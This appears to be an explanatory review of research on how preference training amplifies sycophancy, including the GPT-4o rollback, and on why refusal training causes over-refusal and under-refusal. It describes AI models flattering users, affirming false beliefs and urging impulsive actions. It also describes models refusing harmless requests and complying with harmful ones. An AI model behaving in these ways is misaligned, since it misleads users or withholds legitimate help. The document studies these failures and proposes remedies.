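A small preference in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Consider one prompt that contains a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, let r be the answer's reward, and let π₀ be the probability that the starting model gives that answer. RLHF seeks a high average reward without moving too far from the starting model. In the standard formulation, it maximises

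average reward − (1/β) · KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β lets the model move further in pursuit of reward. The ideal solution gives each answer the probability

π = π₀ · e^(βr) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. In other words, training reweights the answers that the model could already give, and high-reward answers gain at the expense of the rest. It follows that

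change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. Agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than corrections do.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers say that muscle turns into fat, and that each of these receives a reward of 1.0 while each correction receives 0.5. At β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e^1.0 − e^0.5) ≈ 0.225 and Z is about 1.97. Agreement therefore rises by 0.225 / 1.97 ≈ 0.114, from 30% to about 41%. At β = 4 it reaches about 76%.

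These figures are quicker to calculate when all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With a gap of 0.5 and β = 4, training multiplies them by e², or about 7.4, which gives odds of 3.2 and an agreement rate of 76%.

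The starting rate matters as much as the gap. The table applies the same gap of 0.5 to three starting models.

| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 4 | After, β = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.7% | 52% |

If a model almost never agrees with the false belief, its rate of agreement barely changes at β = 1 or β = 4, because training has so few agreeing answers to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues say that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively free of the amplification. But strong enough optimisation will make even a very rare answer common if the reward favours it, as the last column shows.

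Real rewards vary from answer to answer, but when optimisation is weak, only the averages matter. Agreement rises if the *mean reward gap* (the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections) is positive. The rate of agreement changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) × gap, where p is the starting rate. In the example, this formula gives an increase of 0.105 at β = 1, close to the exact 0.114.

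Under stronger optimisation, a few very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers still receive 1.0, but nine corrections in ten receive 0 and the tenth, an especially clear one, receives 5. Corrections still average 0.5, so the mean reward gap is unchanged. At β = 0.1, agreement rises slightly, from 30% to 30.8%. At β = 1, it falls to about 7%, because training strongly favours the few especially clear corrections. Exceptionally persuasive agreeing answers could instead push agreement up, so a developer who relies on an average over ordinary answers can misjudge what heavy training will do.

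### Where the reward gap comes from

Reward models learn their scores from people's comparisons of answers. If the scores of two answers differ by 0.5, the formula for preference training implies that people choose the higher-scoring one about 62% of the time. In the muscle example, a 62 to 38 preference for agreement is therefore enough for training at β = 4 to raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 76%.

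Shapira and colleagues show that the mean reward gap depends on *mixed pairs*, in which a rater compares an agreeing answer with a correction. If P is the chance that raters choose the agreeing answer in a given mixed pair, the log-odds of that choice are ln(P/(1 − P)). If human preferences fit the usual formula, the gap equals the average of these log-odds over the mixed pairs. If they fit only approximately, a large enough bias toward agreement in the mixed pairs still guarantees a positive gap.

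The average is over log-odds, so agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose all corrections score 0. If 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is about 0.09 below that of corrections. A simple count of raters' choices would not reveal this lower average.

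Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models. The results for invalid moral claims in the Meta analysis fit this conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. But across all claims, HH-RLHF showed a stronger preference for agreement than Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in many other respects. A fair test would have both prompt writers and independent raters judge the same answers.

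The bias can also enter when a model grades the answers instead of a person. To test grading criteria that describe social virtues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

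The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with 20 pairs of rubrics. One rubric in each pair promoted a value and the other promoted its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to promote a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to promote the opposite. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10, and by the end was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

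This is good evidence that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but weak evidence of how often it does in practice, because the researchers searched for values likely to have this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

### Testing the gap, and a penalty to cancel it

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones.

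The researchers then used *best-of-N* selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, on a separate Llama 3 model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, the test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. A version of the Llama 3 model that had also been through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version before it, which fits the theory but is only one comparison.

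The 30–40% figure may be partly an effect of style. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing the generating model to support the user in one case and to put accuracy first in the other. The supportive answers may have sounded warmer or more confident, and reward models score confident wording higher regardless of its content. The researchers did not control for length or tone.

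The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the muscle example, training would then multiply the odds of agreement by e^(β(0.5 − λ)). With λ = 0.5 the exponent is zero, so agreement stays at 30% however strong the optimisation. When rewards vary, the penalty for one prompt is

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over corrections. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the training was meant to teach.

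The researchers did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one. The penalty also requires a detector that can identify both agreement and a false belief, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers propose a single average penalty, which would be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. The penalty also only stops training from adding sycophancy, so the 30% of answers that were already wrong would stay wrong.

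### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial system is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

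When training combines several reward signals, changing their weights can turn a reward that discourages agreement into one that encourages it. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 above an agreeing answer, while user feedback scores the agreeing answer 1.0 above the correction. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the correction scores 0.35 higher overall. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher. Adding a useful signal can therefore change which answer training rewards, even when the original signal stays the same.

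OpenAI's tests before release did not measure sycophancy and did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval was a poor check on this update because it was also partly what the update rewarded.

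OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

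The timing leaves little doubt that the update caused the change. The evidence that the thumbs-up reward contributed is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version of the update without that reward.

Independent experiments have also found that users rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsement came away 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers about 9–15% higher in quality and said they were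 more likely to use the model again.

Training on such ratings would reward answers that left people with worse judgment. The study had no neutral condition, though, so participants may have disliked criticism as much as they enjoyed endorsement. Cheng and colleagues infer that this kind of optimisation has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they did not train a model on the ratings.

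They also found that 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time. Tests of factual agreement would miss this, because a post about a quarrel may contain no false statement. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

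### Whether preference training creates the habit

One objection to this account is that language models may echo their users before any preference training. Much human writing consists of replies that accept what the other person just said, so a model could learn to do the same from pretraining. On this view, the habit comes from pretraining, and preference training can amplify it.

The mathematics partly supports the objection. In Shapira and colleagues' mathematical model, training only reweights answers the language model could already give, so it can't produce agreement that starts with zero probability. But few plausible answers have a probability of exactly zero. If training raised agreement from 0.1% to 52%, the increase would still matter to users, even though the language model could already agree.

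Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and inferred that pretraining and fine-tuning had probably contributed. This doesn't show how the base model would have behaved, because the model had already been fine-tuned on example answers. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to match its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it, and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another Claude model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The same reward model can evidently have opposite effects depending on the starting model, the prompts and the method of optimisation.

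In another experiment, a model instructed to agree persuasively with misconceptions wrote 4,096 answers to each one, and Claude 2's reward model selected the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a hypothetical perfect reward model, which always preferred truthful answers, made the selection. A better reward would therefore have removed much of the sycophancy, wherever it came from. For a developer deciding what to fix, this matters more than whether the sycophancy began in pretraining or preference training.

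A model's knowledge should also affect how much training increases agreement. When a model is unsure of a fact, its starting rate of agreement is further from zero, so the same reward gap has a larger effect. This fits the study of repeated false statements that Hedrih described, which the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) covers in more detail. All seven models were more likely to accept false statements when the topic was obscure. GPT-3.5 yielded most and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement within one conversation. However, the study did not compare models before and after preference training, and a model that accepts an obscure falsehood may simply not know that it is false.

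Agreement can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question that invited sycophancy. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question. The profiles were artificial, but many assistants now store similar information about their users, and OpenAI reported that memory had worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases.

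### Agreement and praise inside the model

So far, "agreement" has meant agreeing with users whether they are right or wrong, and a reward that discouraged both kinds would make a model contrary. Whether training can reduce one without the other depends partly on whether the model distinguishes them internally. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple arithmetic and factual statements. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for the answer. Answering "5" is false agreement. If the user had said 6, answering "6" would be sound agreement. "You are brilliant" is praise, whichever answer the model gives. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view, so ignorance could not explain its false agreement.

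Each behaviour's direction at a given layer is the average difference in internal activity between examples with and without the behaviour. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 if they coincide to 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, an open Alibaba model, the directions for false and sound agreement nearly coincided in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The model seems to represent first that an answer agrees with the user and only later whether the agreement is sound. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both.

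The researchers then steered the model along each direction. Steering towards false agreement made false agreement more common but hardly affected sound agreement or praise. Steering away from sound agreement reduced it without much effect on the other two. They could also increase praise alone. Smaller Llama and Qwen models behaved similarly.

In these tests, false agreement always involved a false answer and sound agreement always involved a true one, so the separation may partly reflect how the model represents truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how false agreement relates to honesty more broadly. Separate directions could also still have a shared cause elsewhere in the network, such as neurons that affect both sycophancy and hallucination. But the results suggest that a penalty on false agreement need not make a model reject correct claims, and that it may leave flattery unchanged.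 That could help explain Queen and Zou's finding that newer models are less likely to abandon correct answers when challenged, but more likely to adjust their praise to the user's preferences.

Excessive praise needs its own measure because praise that is kind to a child can be absurd when given to an engineer. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) scored praise as excessive only when it went beyond what the user's contribution and expected ability warranted. By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise, compared with 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Deciding how much praise is warranted takes judgment, and two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers.

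The differences between subjects were much larger than that disagreement could easily explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. The economics and chemistry questions had answer keys, so a rater or a program could check whether the user was right. The study did not examine training, but we would expect this pattern if models learn to flatter mainly where it is hard to show that the praise is undeserved.

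## How refusal generalises: refusing too much and too little

Sycophancy results from rewards that developers chose for other reasons, but developers teach refusal on purpose, usually by pairing harmful requests with refusals in the training data. These examples can cover only a sample of the requests a model will receive, so the model must extend the boundary between "answer" and "refuse" to new ones. This is *boundary generalisation*. The model can err by refusing requests it should answer (over-refusal) or by answering requests it should refuse (under-refusal).

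### A line drawn through examples

Training gives the model examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and the model has to generalise from them to new requests. Many different rules can fit the same examples. If every request marked "refuse" contains a word such as "kill" or "steal", and no request marked "answer" does, a rule based on those words fits the examples as well as a rule based on harm. A model that learns the word-based rule will refuse a programmer's question about killing a frozen process and answer a harmful request that contains none of those words.

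Making a model refuse more or less overall reduces one error but increases the other, whereas changing which requests it refuses can reduce both. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about elections. Training it only on refusals raised its refusal of manipulative requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. The model also began refusing far more requests on other subjects. Unsafe responses to harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of the harmless, dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest test set rose from 2% to 74%.

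The researchers then wrote pairs of requests that shared a political subject and differed only in intent. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data. On new pairs, the model then refused 4.16% of harmless requests, down from 32.94%, and 87.72% of harmful ones, down from 91.88%. This is one model and one topic, but it suggests that training on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones can reduce needless refusals with a fairly small increase in harmful requests answered.

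### Refusal triggers

Harmful requests usually have harmless features too. A request for help making a fake testimonial video seeks help with fraud, but it is also politely worded and about making a video. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that refusal training teaches a model to associate refusal with these harmless features as well. The paper calls them *refusal triggers*. A model that has learned them may refuse harmless requests that share them, such as a polite request for help with a birthday video.

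To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless content, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the rewritten requests. One harmful request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The rewritten version asked how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then paraphrased each rewritten request at three distances from the original. The loosest paraphrase of this one asked how to obtain documents safely from an office, with no mention of a cabinet.

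The fine-tuning minimised a weighted sum,

loss = α · (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on answering harmless ones),

so α = 1 means training on refusals alone. The main test model was Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses. It refused 3.63% of the harmless remainders before this training and 100% after training on refusals alone. With harmless data mixed in (α = 0.2), it refused 71% of the remainders, 64% of the paraphrases that dropped one detail and 45% of the loosest paraphrases. Llama 2, trained by a related method, showed a similar decline with harmless data mixed in, from 67% to 32%.

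The 100% figure is weaker evidence for triggers than it looks, because a model trained without harmless examples may learn to refuse almost everything. This model still refused 96% of the loosest paraphrases. The decline from 71% to 45% is more informative, because refusals became less common as requests moved away from the training examples.

If triggers cause over-refusal, the best harmless examples to train on should be those that contain triggers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, with 248 examples made from the harmless remainders. The table gives the results for Llama3-Uncensored.

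| Test | Before refusal training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, refused: general dialogue (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmless, refused: counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmless, refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Harmless, refused: database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
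| Harmless, refused: hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful, not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Harmful, not refused (HEx-PHI) | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but successful attacks on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. The resulting model still refuses most of the hard look-alikes and also complies with some harmful requests. Xue and colleagues tested four combinations of model and training method on five benchmarks of harmless prompts. Refusals fell below the untreated model's level in two of these 20 cases, equalled it in two and exceeded it in 16, which mostly contradicts their claim that the method brings refusals below that level.

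The trigger account also does not easily explain the mathematics result. The model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all the school mathematics problems, though a problem about apples has little in common with a burglary. Xue and colleagues suggest that matched examples help most where words such as "drop" and "execute" are risky in one setting and routine in another. That might explain the result for database queries but not for arithmetic. Perhaps Alpaca differs so much from the harmful requests that a model can tell the two sets apart by style, and then refuses anything written in an unfamiliar style. Matched examples would prevent this because they differ from the harmful requests mainly in purpose.

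The closeness of the match seems to matter a lot. When the researchers built the harmless training data from paraphrases missing one detail, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%, about as high as with Alpaca. Since they varied only the harmless data, this is better evidence of a cause than the refusal rates on the remainders. But they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a reply that lectures the user without helping could be counted as an answer.

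### Similarities already present after pretraining

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, argue that the confusion begins in the base model, which already treats harmful requests and harmless look-alikes as similar, so training it to refuse one kind inevitably makes it refuse the other. One of their examples pairs a question about eliminating jobs at a company with a question about "terminating" people the user dislikes.

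Their argument starts from how training on one prompt changes a model's output on another. Suppose a training step uses prompt x with target answer y. For a different prompt x′, the log-probabilities of the next token change by approximately

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

Here η is the step size, and G is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's token scores, which depends on how far the current output is from the target. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The important term, K, measures how much the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. If K is large, a refusal taught on x carries over to x′.

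Lu and colleagues estimated K for the first token of the reply, reasoning that this token largely determines whether a refusal follows. They used 25 each of harmful requests, look-alikes and ordinary requests. The similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes was high from the start of refusal training and barely changed. Early in training, one model's probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10%.

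To reduce this similarity, they added a stage before refusal training. It pushes the model's internal activity for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stay frozen. Refusal training then used the same 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals as before. With the extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of OR-Bench's look-alikes instead of 34%, and the share of its responses to harmful requests that were safe fell only from 95% to 94%. Llama 3 8B improved from 59% to 85% on the look-alikes, but its score on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

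This is good evidence that similarity between requests contributes to over-refusal, because the extra stage was the only difference between the two training procedures. It is weaker evidence that pretraining is the cause. The look-alikes in XSTest are meant to resemble harmful requests, so high similarity is unsurprising, and 25 requests of each kind is a small sample.

A training set can also label every look-alike correctly and still produce over-refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this by comparing gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the weights. For a harmless request, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. One small training step on harmful requests changes m by about

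η · (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm,

where g_harm is the average gradient from the harmful requests, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that the harmless request would produce if its target were a refusal or a helpful answer. If g_harm aligns better with g_refuse than with g_help, the step makes a refusal more likely.

Chen and colleagues found this kind of imbalance for look-alikes in Llama 2 7B. The gradients from harmful requests were also much more similar to each other than those from harmless requests, probably because refusals resemble each other more than helpful answers do. A hundred gradients of length 1 that point the same way sum to a length of 100, but a hundred unrelated ones sum to only about 10. The refusals can therefore outweigh an equal number of correctly labelled harmless examples.

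Chen and colleagues also plotted Llama 2's activity and found that harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were distinguishable in a middle layer but overlapped increasingly in later ones. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences, so the overlap may be partly an artefact. The separation in the middle layer is less likely to be one, and it suggests that the model has information it could use to tell the requests apart.

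### What would decide between the two accounts

The two accounts overlap, since a trigger can spread only to requests that the model already treats as similar. But if the main cause is the associations learned during refusal training, better refusal data should be enough to fix the problem. If it is inherited similarity, changing the data should help little unless something first separates the requests inside the model.

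A typical refusal in a training set opens with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explains the danger. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on several versions of a dataset of 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The versions differed only in the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B behaved after training on each version.

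| Answer to harmful requests in training | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then explanation | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

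All the versions began from the same base model and used the same requests, so similarities inherited from pretraining cannot explain why one version answered 39% of the look-alikes and another 80%. The friendly opening did almost as much harm as the apology, which suggests that the problem is the repeated opening more than the words of refusal. A fixed opening is an easy response for the model to produce whenever a surface feature looks familiar, whereas an explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal doesn't fit a question about balloons.

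Kim and Kim also trained five models, each with the stock refusal attached only to training requests that contained one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". On harmless requests containing their own chosen word, the models answered 61% on average, while models trained with a different chosen word answered 72% of the same requests. The gap was only about three requests out of 50 for "kill" and "money", but it was in the same direction for all five words. This supports the claim that refusal training creates triggers.

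Lu and colleagues' extra stage instead changed the similarity and left the refusal data alone, which also reduced over-refusal. Both causes therefore seem to be real, but how much each contributes is unknown. Lu and colleagues also tried adding 250 look-alikes with helpful answers to the training data. On OR-Bench, this raised the share of look-alikes answered from 34% to 53% in Qwen2.5-7B but left Llama 3 at 59%. These results seem to conflict with the large gains Xue and colleagues got from 248 examples. However, Lu and colleagues did not derive their look-alikes from the harmful requests in the training set, and they mixed them with 20,000 generic examples.

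A better test would train four copies of one model, one for each combination of generic or matched harmless data, with or without the stage that separates the requests. If matched data alone removed nearly all the over-refusal, inherited similarity would matter little in practice. If adding the separating stage to matched data still produced a large improvement, developers would need to address both causes.

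### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Neither account of why a model refuses the wrong requests settles whether it misclassifies them as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that it often does not. They compared a model's internal activity at the last token of the user's request with its activity slightly later, at the end of the standard tokens that mark where the user's turn stops and the assistant's begins.

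Researchers sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. At the end of each request, the model's internal activity clustered mostly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one. A few tokens later, just before the reply, the activity clustered by whether the model would refuse.

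Zhao and colleagues then took a direction from each point, one for harm and one for refusal. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. Adding either direction to the activity for a harmless request made the model refuse it, so the researchers could not distinguish the directions by refusals alone. They added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". These interventions are evidence that the harm direction affects the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly affects the reply.

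Each error can therefore arise in two ways. A model may refuse a harmless request because it represents the request as harmful, or because something else activates refusal. It may grant a harmful request because it does not detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but does not refuse. Training on more examples of what counts as harmful might help the model detect harm, but would not necessarily make it refuse when it does.

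The distinction also affects how to read one of Xue and colleagues' results. They measured Llama 2's internal activity at the final token and found that it was closer to the activity for refusal triggers when the model refused a harmless request than when it answered one. If that token came after the request, near the start of the reply, the resemblance may only mean that the model was about to refuse in both cases.

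Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a classifier that flags harmful requests however the model replies. It was particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused. But Lu and colleagues report that classifiers that use internal activity to separate harmful requests from look-alikes remain unsatisfactory on recent models. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activity varied along more directions during over-refusal than during refusals of harmful requests, so removing a single direction may leave much of the over-refusal in place. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that abstentions for lack of knowledge also appear to share part of the refusal mechanism.

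### Why models grant harmful requests

One cause of under-refusal is a gap in the training examples. Developers often have a model write its own refusals for training, then discard any reply that isn't a refusal. When López-Ávila and colleagues did this with one attempt per request, 8,009 harmful requests, about 20% of the total, had no usable refusal. These are probably the requests the model was most inclined to answer, so discarding them removes the examples it most needs. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79, but the researchers did not establish that filling the gap produced a better model.

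Learning to be helpful can also weaken a model's refusals. Post-training includes far more examples of helpful answers than of refusals, and a model can generalise from them to help with harmful requests, just as it can learn to refuse harmless ones. This could explain why models granted more harmful requests after Xue and colleagues added matched harmless examples.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied this effect in 138 versions of eight open chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instructions and programming tasks usually weakened refusal, while school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly did not. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, complied with 0.7% of harmful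 requests before fine-tuning, 34–59% after training on general or programming instructions, and at most 1.4% after training on mathematics or medical questions.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether these models had stopped recognising harm. They trained a probe on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, and applied it unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models (AUROC of at least 0.9987), including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

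The change appeared just before the reply, where harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the two groups, relative to their spread, was typically 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the smaller the gap (a rank correlation of −0.87). Some change at that point is normal after any fine-tuning. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also became less accurate there, but its decline was much less closely correlated with the loss of refusal.

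These results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal have separate signals. They also suggest why the type of harmless data matters. Harmful and harmless requests for a plan or instructions can have the same form, so harmless examples that always answer such requests may teach the model to treat that form as a cue to answer, the reverse of a refusal trigger. Mathematics problems rarely have that form, although mathematics training did weaken refusal in one of the eight models.

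The probe results are limited because the harmful requests in the test were mostly blatant, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions rather than requests that resemble harmful ones. The models may therefore recognise obvious harm reliably but miss it in less familiar requests.

If the weak point is the link between recognising harm and refusing, training could try to strengthen that link directly. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harm and refusal directions together and reports better resistance to misuse without more over-refusal.

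### Judging the answer instead of the request

All the training described so far teaches the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. This works badly for *dual-use* requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's researchers gave o3, a model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical information about igniting fireworks remotely. It answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so at least one response was wrong.

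Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5. A *safe completion* gives as much help as the safety rules allow. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response the reward

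r = h · s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or pointing to a safe alternative.

In an invented example, a full answer to a dual-use question scores h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general answer scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. But an answer with a minor violation can still earn a higher reward if it is sufficiently more helpful. A more detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, for instance, would earn 0.72. Training is stricter when the grader marks down small violations more heavily.

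OpenAI also changed the grader's rules. Under the earlier policy on illegal activity, the grader checked whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, it checks whether the response would make harm materially easier, so the model can answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview. The model should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

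To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, then compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe responses to malicious requests were also more helpful, by an average of more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

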